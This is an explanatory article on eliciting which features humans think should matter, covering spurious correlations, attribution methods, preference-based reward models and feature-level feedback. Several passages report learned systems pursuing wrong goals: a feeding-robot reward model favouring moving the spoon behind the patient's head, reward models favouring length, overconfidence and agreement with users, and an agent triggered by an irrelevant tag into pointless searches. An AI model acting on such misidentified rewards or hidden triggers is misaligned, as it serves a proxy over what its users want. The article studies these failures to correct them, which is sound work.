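# Eliciting human feature priorities to guide how models are explained and trained

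## Why labels do not tell a learner what matters

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of having someone write its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the most common kind, a person supplies the inputs and labels each one with the right answer. Eliciting human feature priorities means also learning from that person, by asking or by inference, which aspects of the input made the answer right. Researchers use this information to train models that rely on those aspects, and to explain a model's decisions in terms that its users care about.

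A feature is a measurable aspect of an input, such as a word in an email, a region of an image or a robot's distance from a laptop. A label is the answer a person attaches to an input, such as "spam" for an email. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The aim is generalisation, which means doing well on new inputs, since the training examples already have answers.

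Researchers usually check generalisation by testing the model on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. These test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so any quirk of that source appears in both. The test therefore doesn't show how the model will do on out-of-distribution data, which come from different conditions, such as X-rays from another hospital.

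### Two features that always agree

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, distinguishes wolves from huskies using the animal's shape (+1 for wolf-like, −1 for husky-like) and the background (+1 for snow, −1 for no snow). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "wolf" if the total is above zero. In the training photographs, every wolf stands on snow and no husky does. Here are three possible sets of weights and the scores they produce.

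| Photograph | Shape | Background | Rule A: weights 2 and 0 | Rule B: weights 0 and 2 | Rule C: weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: wolf on snow | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Training: husky, no snow | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| New: husky on snow | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| New: wolf, no snow | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | −1 |

All three rules get every training photograph right, with identical scores. On the two new photographs, rule A is right both times and the other two are wrong both times. The training labels cannot distinguish the rules because the two features always have the same value, x, in training, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)x and depends only on the sum of the weights. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, and more photographs of the same kind would not narrow the choice.

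Snow in this example is a spurious feature, meaning it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in real text. The experimenters filtered restaurant reviews so that the positive ones mentioned ambiance and the negative ones did not, and the model learned to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appeared.

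Since the labels leave the choice open, something else has to determine it. Many training methods keep weights small, which in the table would mean weights of 1 and 1, and both new photographs would then score exactly zero. The model's design also affects which rule it learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fitted the data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned location. A convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image, could not have learned that rule. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although most people would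 say shape.

### Wolves, newsgroups and larger models

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the experiment behind the wolf and husky example. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. These included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned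 snow.

That study was small and used a contrived classifier, so it offers evidence about what people notice but little about how often real classifiers go wrong. In a less contrived case from the same paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" scored 94% on set-aside messages, partly because of words such as "Posting" in the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words, scored higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the set-aside messages (88.6%), so anyone choosing by the usual test, accuracy on set-aside messages, would have picked the worse classifier.

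The evidence on whether larger models avoid the problem is mixed. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text. In one test, the model has to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may point to the wrong answer. They scored each model on the combination of car, background and object that it handled worst. Across the models, size had a correlation of 0.68 with ordinary image recognition but only 0.05 with this worst-case score. Models trained on more data still did better (a correlation of 0.41), and so did models trained on better data. Those trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These correlations are rough because public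 models differ in many ways. But when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on average, though they did better about as often as they did worse.

Spurious features can also change a model's behaviour in ways that testing its answers will not detect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained language-model agents to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a code interpreter. In one run, they put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index marker in front of every factual training question. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent ran searches on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% for the same problems without it. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still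 answer correctly. The agent formed such habits only for search, the tool it had learned to use well.

### Seeing which features a model used

An attribution explains a model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan decision, where an attribution might score the applicant's job, salary and age.

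The input gradient, one of the simplest attributions, measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed (the derivative of the output with respect to that input). For the rules in the table, the gradients are just the weights. Rule A has a gradient of 2 for shape and 0 for background, and rule B has the reverse, so the gradients distinguish two classifiers that no test on the original photographs could tell apart. In a real network, the gradient varies from one example to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it is also hard to read when the model is very confident, because the output has flattened off and the gradient is close to zero.

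LIME, the method behind the explanations in the husky study, needs no access to the model's internals. It builds a simple approximation of the model's behaviour near one input. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum g, in which each patch is either present (1) or absent (0), to the model's outputs f by minimising the total of π × (f − g)² over all the copies. The factor π is larger for copies that resemble the original. Only a few patches may have nonzero weights, and those weights are the explanation. For text, LIME uses words instead of patches. The approximation holds only near that one input, and it cannot capture some behaviour at all. For example, if a model calls sepia photographs "retro", the cause is the tint of the whole picture, which no selection of patches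 can express.

Neither method can determine whether a feature should count, because that takes someone who knows the subject. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves. It reached 99% accuracy, which they found suspicious because the task is so difficult. A gradient-based attribution showed that the network was relying on the gel under the leaf. When they replaced the background with the average colour of the images, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They call such a model "right for the wrong reasons" and propose having an expert correct its explanations, then retraining it.

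### Comparisons and demonstrations

Many tasks have no single right answer to use as a label, but people can still say which of two answers or robot movements they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a learned function that scores options or behaviour by how much a person would want them. Another system then learns to produce whatever scores highly.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If options A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

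P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scored option a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, of being chosen. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave one option a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that option and 1.31 if they chose the other.

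Preference comparisons have a similar problem to the one in the wolf table. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of people choosing mushrooms, where a chef wants flavour and a collector wants an exotic look. If one mushroom beats another by one point on both flavour and looks, a reward model that puts all its weight on flavour predicts the choice with probability 0.73, and so does one that puts all its weight on looks. The comparison therefore doesn't show which feature the person cared about.

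A reward model is also harder to get right than a classifier, because the system trained on it searches for high scores and may find them far from the reward model's training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated feeding robot on 52,326 comparisons. It ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly. But in nearly all the recorded movements the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between spoon and mouth agreed with the signed difference in their positions, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference, and so favoured moving the spoon on behind the patient's head. A robot trained on this reward succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches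 an itch, the figures were 1% and 97%.

Reward models for chatbots have similar biases. They often score long answers highly whether or not the answers are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), and they can favour exclamation marks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models still favour overconfidence and agreement with the user, among other things. Length bias is hard to correct because length does partly indicate quality, and a blanket penalty can remove useful content along with the padding.

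A demonstration, in which a person performs the task so that a learner can infer the goal, leaves the same gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations even when there are infinitely many of them. This ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The ambiguity does damage when reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where agents confuse getting the coin with running to the right. A recording of an expert player would fit both goals equally well,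 but the goals would lead to different behaviour if the coin were moved.

### What a person can add, and what "matters" means

There are two ways to resolve the ambiguity in the wolf table. One is to find a photograph in which the animal and the background point to different labels. A single husky on snow, with its label and a target score of −2, adds the equation −w₁ + w₂ = −2, which together with w₁ + w₂ = 2 leaves only rule A. But someone has to know that such a photograph is needed, and the number of feature combinations grows quickly, with ten yes-or-no features giving 1,024. The other way is for a person to say "ignore the background", which sets w₂ to zero and leaves only rule A without any new photographs.

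Such a remark expresses a feature priority, which is a person's stated or implied judgement of which features should matter for a decision, and how much. *Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, starts from a database tool whose users pick out rows they want and rows they don't, which shows what they want but not why. The paper suggests also letting users mark the columns they judged by, or letting a doctor give a raised white cell count an importance of 0.8 and a fever 0.4. It also warns that such reasons tend to be local to each case. For example, a hiring panel may credit one candidate's doctorate and publications, and the next one's years in industry.

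The word "matters" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a feature that causes the outcome, one that predicts it, or one that a person cares about. In Peng and colleagues' example, green mushrooms tend to be zestier. Zest causes the chef's enjoyment and colour only predicts it, but a collector may care about the green itself. If asked what mattered, both might well answer "colour", and only their reactions to a bland green mushroom would show the difference.

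When researchers call a feature causal, they mean roughly that the right answer keeps depending on it when conditions change. A cloudy patch on an X-ray can be causal in this sense even though the pneumonia causes the patch. People may also want a model to ignore a feature that predicts well. For example, an employer may insist that an applicant's sex must not count, even if it predicts past hiring decisions very well. Following that priority could lower the model's accuracy on the old records, but that would not be a reason to reject it.

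"Pragmatic" is a common word in this field and has two senses. A feature can be pragmatic because it is relevant to a person's purpose, as savings are to someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. The second sense, from linguistics, concerns what a listener infers from what a speaker chose to say or leave out. Peng and colleagues use the word in this second sense, in which someone who praises a mushroom's colour and shape implies that its weight was unimportant.

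Reliance on spurious features is hard to cure when labels come without reasons. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of image-reading models on misleading pictures, reaches the same conclusion. Supplying the reasons takes several steps, and information can be lost at each one. Someone has to elicit a person's feature priorities and then encode them in a form that a learner can use, such as a relevance mask, which is a list of ones and zeros marking which features should count. The encoded priorities are then used to train a model or to shape the explanations it gives. The last step is to test the model on data where the features predict different labels, because a model that ignored the person's priorities completely could score just as well on data where the features predict the same label.

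## Asking people directly which features matter

The most direct way to get feedback like "ignore the background", which would have fixed the wolf classifier, is to ask people for it. Questions can cover whether a feature matters, how much it matters, whether it raises or lowers the model's output, or which of several features matters most. They can also be open-ended. Much of the early work used yes-or-no questions about text, where the features are words that people can read and judge.

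### Labelling words as well as documents

In active learning, the learning program chooses which examples a person should label next, usually those it is least sure about. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, added questions about words and short phrases. To estimate how much perfect answers could help, they first ranked the features in 42 text-sorting problems by how well they predicted the category, using the full set of labels, which a real learner would not have. They then trained classifiers on only the top-ranked features. With seven labelled documents, this raised the average F1 score on 20 newsgroup topics from 0.07 to 0.22, where 1 means the classifier finds every document on the topic and no others. With 1,000 labelled documents, the classifiers did better with all the features. Knowing which features matter helps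 most when labels are scarce, because a handful of documents gives little evidence about which words predict the category.

Eight people then judged features for five of the problems. They saw one word or phrase at a time and chose between "relevant" and "not relevant/don't know". On average they picked out 65% of the 20 best features, and 58% of the features they picked were among those 20. The corresponding figures for the classifier's own ranking after 50 labelled documents were only 38% and 35%. Judging a feature took 2.8 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds for a document. One participant, who had no background in finance, often confused articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 useful features. A person can see that "shares" will help to separate two topics without knowing which topic it belongs to. Another participant rejected "ct",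 a very useful word for the earnings topic, because they didn't realise it stood for cents.

To use the answers, Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the count of every relevant word by 10 and left the other counts alone. They tested this by replaying the stored answers during training. The score after seven documents rose from 0.04 to 0.60 for stories about Hurricane Mitch and from 0.61 to 0.73 for earnings. Most of the useful words came up within about ten rounds, and questions about features added little after that. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) later presented DUALIST, an annotation tool that takes labels for both documents and words and retrains fast enough for a person to work with it live.

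### Questions from robots

A robot that learns from one or two demonstrations has the same need. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) began by studying what people ask when they learn this way. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles as a stand-in for making a sandwich, and could ask the experimenter anything. Of their questions, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a verdict on an attempt, and 4% asked to see something done. Among the feature questions, 35% asked whether a feature had to have a particular value, as in "The circle on the top, it has to be green?", 28% asked whether a feature mattered at all, and 27% asked whether a given value was allowed.

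In a second experiment, 18 people taught a robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and then answered its scripted questions. Thirteen of them thought the feature questions were the smartest. These took 7.2 seconds to answer on average, or 4.1 seconds excluding cases where the experimenter had to repeat the question. Judging a movement took 3.3 seconds, and giving a new demonstration took 24.1. Each skill was paired with only one type of question, and Simon learned nothing from the replies, so these figures reflect people's opinions of the questions and the time they took to answer.

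Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did measure learning. Their participants watched two simulated drives, chose the one they preferred, and then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the choice. The reward was a weighted sum of the features. To learn from the answers, the researchers assumed that a person names feature f with probability

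P(f) = exp(β θ_f |Δ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β θ_i |Δ_i|),

where θ_f is the feature's weight, Δ_f is the difference between the two drives on that feature, and β is higher for people who answer more reliably.

Asking which feature matters can separate the chef, who wants flavour, from the collector, who wants looks, which the choice alone could not do in the earlier mushroom comparison. With β = 1, a one-point difference on each feature and a weight of 1 on the feature each person cares about, the chef answers "flavour" with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the collector with probability 0.27. Hearing "flavour" therefore multiplies the odds that the person is the chef rather than the collector by 2.7.

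Ten students answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. They then compared the two resulting cars in ten new situations and chose the one trained with feature answers 74% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the feature question, because students gave more information in the 20 queries that included it. The program also tended to pick pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, which may have made choosing between them easier. Basu and colleagues also tried letting simulated users reply "I don't know", which helped. But when they had the program account for this reply when choosing questions, learning became about as slow as with no feature questions, which surprised them.

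### Five forms of question

| Form | What the person sees | What the program records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One feature and two buttons | 1 or 0 | Quick to answer, but loses degree and direction |
| Graded | One feature and a slider | A number, such as 0.8 | People use the scale differently and crowd its top end |
| Ranking | A list to put in order | An order, without distances | The person has to read the whole list |
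| Direction | A feature and an outcome | Plus or minus | Takes more knowledge than judging relevance |
| Free text | An empty box | A sentence | Someone has to translate it into features |

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important various qualities of an AI system's responses were to them, using sliders from 0 to 100. The ratings were crowded together. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89 and fluency 87, and 33 people gave the same number to all seven qualities in the analysis. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's ratings around that person's own average.

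Ranking features forces people to choose among them. In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues gave 58 people a list of 22 facts about themselves and had them pick and rank the five they would most want a health-prediction model to have. They were confident in their rankings, yet most said they would rather use a set that a computer had chosen.

Questions about the direction of a feature's effect suit experts. In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) asked two blood-cancer specialists whether a given mutation was relevant to a patient's response to a given drug, and if so, whether it went with a stronger or weaker response. Answers about direction improved predictions more than answers about relevance did.

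Free text captures answers that the other forms don't allow. Gajos, in *Beyond Feature Relevance*, asked people to choose between pairs of digital cameras and explain why. Some named a single feature ("I hate AA batteries"). Others gave a combination, such as a Nikon that is also an SLR, or a threshold, a trade-off against price, or a feature that appeared only in the product description. When Gajos added these explanations to the training data, combinations and thresholds each improved accuracy modestly, but more than plain statements of relevance did. The study was a pilot and gives no figures. Another problem with free text is that respondents may now use generative AI to write it. Li and colleagues discarded 49 of the 107 responses to their second survey, which asked people what an AI system should know to predict their salary, because those respondents admitted using generative AI to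 complete it.

Questions also differ in scope, since a feature can matter for one example and not for the rest. Dix (2025), in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations*, added both levels to the database tool in which users pick out the rows they want. Users can click a column header to mark the whole column as important or as one to ignore, or click a cell to do the same for a single row. The tool learns a decision tree, a series of tests on the columns, by choosing at each step the test that best separates wanted rows from unwanted ones. It leaves out ignored columns and multiplies the separation scores of important ones by a fixed factor. The effect of a marked cell depends on how many of the rows remaining at that step have such marks. A single mark therefore has little effect near the top of the tree, where many rows remain, and much more effect close to the test that decides its own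 row. In Dix's example, a query had used the name "Tom" to pick out a row, and marking that cell as unimportant removed the name from the query.

### From an answer to a prior

Most other systems turn the answer into a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of a weight is before the model has seen any data. Suppose that y = wx plus random noise with variance σ², and that the prior for w is a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². A small τ² means that w is probably close to zero. The most plausible weight, given the data, is

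w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²).

This is ridge regression with one feature. If Σxy = 5, Σx² = 10 and σ² = 1, the data alone would give a weight of 0.5. If someone has called the feature relevant, a prior variance of 1 gives a weight of 5/11, or 0.45. If they have called it irrelevant, a prior variance of 0.01 gives 5/110, or 0.045.

Enough data can override the prior. With 100 times as much data of the same kind, the weight on the supposedly irrelevant feature returns to 500/1,100, or about 0.45. That is useful if the person was wrong, but harmful if the feature is spurious and the new data come from the same flawed source. The prior does keep its influence where the labels cannot determine the individual weights. In the wolf table, the data fix only the sum of the two weights, at 2. Giving shape a variance of 1 and background a variance of 0.01 splits that sum in the same proportion, into 1.98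 and 0.02, and more photographs of the same kind would not change the split. The husky on snow then scores −1.96, which is correct.

Raghavan and colleagues used a closely related method, multiplying word counts by 10. A weight one-tenth the size then has the same effect, so a method that penalises large weights penalises that word much less. In ridge regression, multiplying the count by 10 is equivalent to multiplying the word's prior variance by 100.

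A prior can also encode the direction of a feature's effect. In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions* (Micallef, Sundin and colleagues, 2016), "relevant" meant that a keyword raises the number of citations a paper gets within artificial intelligence, so a marked keyword received a wider prior that allowed only positive weights. The model had 457 keywords and 81 training papers. Answers from 23 machine-learning researchers reduced its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and truth) from 0.93 to 0.84 on average, and every participant's answers helped.

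Sundin and colleagues gave each feature some probability of having exactly zero weight, and initially assumed that their experts would be right nine times in ten. If a feature starts with a one-in-three chance of being relevant, an answer of "relevant" from such an expert raises that to 0.82, and "irrelevant" lowers it to 0.05. An answer about direction shifts the odds between positive and negative weights in the same way. On a dataset with 3,032 genetic features and only 51 patients, using the experts' knowledge reduced the prediction error by 8%. *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (2016) describes a system that asks which features are similar. The system encodes the answers as correlations in the prior, so evidence about one feature's weight also changes the estimates for similar features.

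### Double counting

All these calculations treat the person's answer as evidence independent of the training data, but it may not be. Micallef and colleagues' participants could see a chart of the training data while they answered, and most of them consulted it. Someone who has seen such statistics may repeat them as if they were their own knowledge, and the model then counts the same data twice. This strengthens any accidental pattern in a small training set.

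*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) develops a correction for double counting when users' answers echo the model's own estimates. The model predicted star ratings from the words in reviews of kitchen products, and after training it estimated a 0.89 probability that "best" was a relevant word. Users who saw that estimate answered 0.90 on average. These probabilities correspond to odds of 8.1 to 1 and 9 to 1. A program that treats the users' answer as independent evidence multiplies the odds to get 73 to 1, a probability of 0.99, even though the users have added almost no information.

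The correction assumes that users combine the estimate they see with what they already know, following Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If m is the model's estimate and u is the user's answer, the user's own contribution is then

[u / (1 − u)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)].

For "best", the users' contribution is 1.1 to 1, and updating the model with it gives 0.90, the figure the users stated. For "recommend", the model's estimate was 0.16 and the users' average answer was 0.74. The users' contribution here is about 15 to 1, so the correction keeps nearly all of what they knew.

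Daee and colleagues tested this on 48 students and researchers, three of whom they excluded for skipping most of the questions or rushing. The participants moved sliders to show how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. For 23 of them the sliders started at zero, and for the other 22 they started at the model's estimates. The model had 500 training reviews, and these were its average errors on 4,649 others:

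| Condition | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No answers from users | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates, no correction | 1.744 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates, with correction | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22. It also reduced the correlation between their answers and the model's estimates from 0.46 to about zero.

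The correction makes a strong assumption, though, that users rely on the estimate they are shown. If a user ignores the estimate and answers 0.90 from experience, the correction discards nearly all of that real evidence. Ten of the 22 users said they had not paid much attention to the estimates. The correction helped them too, although less on average than it helped the rest. Perhaps the starting positions influenced them without their noticing, as would be expected from anchoring, the pull of a number that one has just seen. Daee and colleagues did not report how the same adjustment would affect answers from people who had seen no estimates, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing copied information.

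### Too many features, and features without names

With 12 drugs and 3,032 genetic features, Sundin and colleagues had 36,384 possible questions. Their program chose questions whose answers it estimated would change its predictions most, or that the expert seemed likely to be able to answer. On average, this took less than 30% of the effort of asking in random order. But Daee and colleagues point out that choosing questions this way also ties the answers to the training data.

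Grouping features gives people a shorter list to judge. Hospital records contain hundreds of narrow codes, whereas a doctor thinks about conditions such as anxiety. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a program that asks the user for one code that belongs to a concept, then proposes others for the user to accept or reject. The concept counts as present if any of its codes appears in the record. The program proposes the feature that the user seems most likely to accept, out of the 5% that would most improve its predictions. A doctor might reject "other insomnia" as a sign of anxiety even if including it would improve the predictions, and the program must then leave it out of the concept.

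After ten proposals per concept, the definitions were right for 78% of psychiatric patients, compared with 60% when users used the same number of answers to label patients. But predictions of whether a patient with depression would be prescribed an antipsychotic drug were 61% accurate, compared with 67% for a method that was hard to inspect. Lage and Doshi-Velez used only simulated users, who never made mistakes, so the study doesn't show how well real doctors would do.

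Some features have no name that a person would recognise. The robot Simon could ask about these by demonstrating them. For example, it could tilt a bottle in several ways and ask whether the angle mattered, without mentioning axes or degrees. Demonstration works for a robot's movements, but Basu and colleagues note that their own method needs features that someone can explain to users, which is often impossible for the features that neural networks learn.

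The reverse problem is that people name qualities that the model has no direct measure of. Chen and colleagues compared the slider ratings with the scores that the same people gave to 29,347 AI responses. People who put a high priority on a quality favoured responses from models that other people saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. The measures may be poor, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people misjudge themselves. But a system that turned the sliders directly into weights on such measures would have learned little. More concrete statements matched people's scores better. For example, people whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores.

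### When the answer is "it depends"

Simon asked whether it could pour the drink from different heights. A participant said afterwards that yes or no was not enough because "it depended", and another had said yes to a question about cereal but meant it only for a full box. A single weight cannot express either answer. In the extreme case, the right label depends only on whether two features agree, as when a key has to fit a lock. Both features are then needed to predict the label because neither is informative alone, and no pair of separate weights gives the right answer every time.

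Asking about combinations of features takes far more questions. Micallef and colleagues' 457 keywords, for example, form 104,196 pairs. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets users say which features depend on the situation. For those features only, the robot shows two situations and asks in which one the feature is better respected. When people mark single cells, as in Query-by-Browsing, a reason can also hold in one case and not in another, but the reasons may then conflict. Dix and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by the reasons people gave, so that a model can learn several valid ways of reaching the same decision.

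## Inferring priorities from what people mention and omit

A list of questions about features gets tedious as it grows. People also give reasons unprompted, and a learner can draw conclusions from both the features they mention and the ones they leave out. Peng and colleagues based a method for training reward models on this idea and called it pragmatic feature preferences, using "pragmatic" in its linguistic sense.

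### Why an omission is informative

If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob will assume she didn't eat them all, although her sentence would still be true if she had. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical account of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says.

Suppose Bob initially thinks it equally likely that Alice ate all the cookies or only some of them. A literal listener who heard "all" would know she ate every cookie, while one who heard "some" would still put the odds at 50–50. Suppose also that Alice chooses among true statements in proportion to how likely a literal listener would be to guess correctly after hearing each one. If she ate every cookie, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 0.5, so she says "some" a third of the time. If she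 left a few, she always says "some" because "all" would be false. On hearing "some", Bob should therefore put the probability that she left a few at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

We can draw similar inferences from the reasons people give for a preference. A chef who says "I chose it for the flavour" could have said "flavour and smell", and probably would have if smell had mattered as much. The omission is evidence that smell mattered less, but, like Bob's 0.75, it isn't conclusive.

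Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, applied this reasoning to booking flights. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more than the price, and the user may still prefer to pay less when other things are equal. A system that used only the choice might instead infer that the user likes expensive flights. Their model treats a sentence partly as a way of picking out a flight and partly as a description of the user's tastes. They tested it on sentences from a game in which one person described flights and another booked them. Using the tastes it had inferred, the model picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time. A version that used the sentences only to identify flights was right 52.8% of the time, and one that used them only as descriptions was right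 57.8% of the time. In one game, the model inferred the user's preferences about price and number of stops from the user's words, and about arrival time, which the user had not mentioned, from the flight itself.

An earlier program used a cruder rule. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), people taught a learner to collect coloured shapes by sending it chat messages. After each message, the program lowered the weights of all the features the message left out, on the assumption that teachers mention what is important. It also treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise. With live teachers, the program averaged 42.8% of the maximum score using both rules and 34.7% using neither. Human learners averaged 44.3%. The live test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule about omissions, because it added both rules at once.

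### Scoring options and single features

Peng and colleagues assume that the reward for an option a is a weighted sum over its n features:

R(a) = θ₁R₁(a₁) + θ₂R₂(a₂) + … + θₙRₙ(aₙ).

Here aⱼ is the value of feature j, Rⱼ is a score for that value, and θⱼ is the feature's weight. For mushrooms, R might give green a higher score than brown, and θ would determine how much colour counts overall.

The person first chooses between two options. The pairwise loss is the usual penalty under the Bradley-Terry model. The person also compares the options on each feature, answering questions such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" The same model gives the probability of each answer:

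P(aⱼ preferred to bⱼ) = e^(Rⱼ(aⱼ)) / (e^(Rⱼ(aⱼ)) + e^(Rⱼ(bⱼ))).

The per-feature loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities for the answers the person gave. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses,

L = (1 − λ) L_pair + λ L_feature,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen mushroom a probability of 0.73 but has learned nothing about the person's taste in colour or smell, so it gives the person's answer about each feature a probability of 0.5. The pairwise loss is 0.31, the per-feature losses are about 0.69 each and add up to 1.39, and the total with λ = 0.5 is 0.85. The per-feature loss therefore strongly pushes the feature scores to change, even though the model already predicts the choice fairly well.

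However, the per-feature formula does not contain the weight θⱼ. Someone can prefer green to brown but hardly care about colour when choosing a mushroom. The weights must be inferred from choices between whole options, and those comparisons could not distinguish the chef from the collector.

### Swapping what went unmentioned

To learn more about the weights, Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe which features mattered to their choice. The program treats any feature they leave out as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the original label.

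In the earlier example, one mushroom beat another by one point on both flavour and looks. If the person says "flavour", the program swaps the two mushrooms' scores for looks, so the chosen mushroom is now one point ahead on flavour and one point behind on looks. A reward model with all its weight on flavour still gives the choice a probability of 0.73, but one with all its weight on looks now gives it 0.27, and its penalty rises from 0.31 for the original pair to 1.31 for the new one. The swap creates the same kind of counterexample as the husky on snow, so nobody has to find one.

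The effect on training is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let d be the amount by which the reward model thinks the named features favour the chosen option, and s the amount by which it thinks the unmentioned features do. The combined penalty for the original pair and a copy with all the unmentioned features swapped is

log(1 + e^−(d + s)) + log(1 + e^−(d − s)).

For any given d, this is smallest when s is zero, so the swapped copy pushes the model towards explaining the choice using only the features the person named.

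The program makes a new pair for every combination of unmentioned features. If k of them differ between the options, that gives 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs, or 31 when k is five. These pairs all depend on one description, so they are not independent evidence. If the person forgot to mention a feature, 16 of the 31 pairs swap it.

### When the label is still right

Whether a swap is valid depends on the person's true rewards. Suppose someone prefers A to B, and let d and s now stand for the true contributions of the named and unmentioned features. Then

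R(A) − R(B) = d + s.

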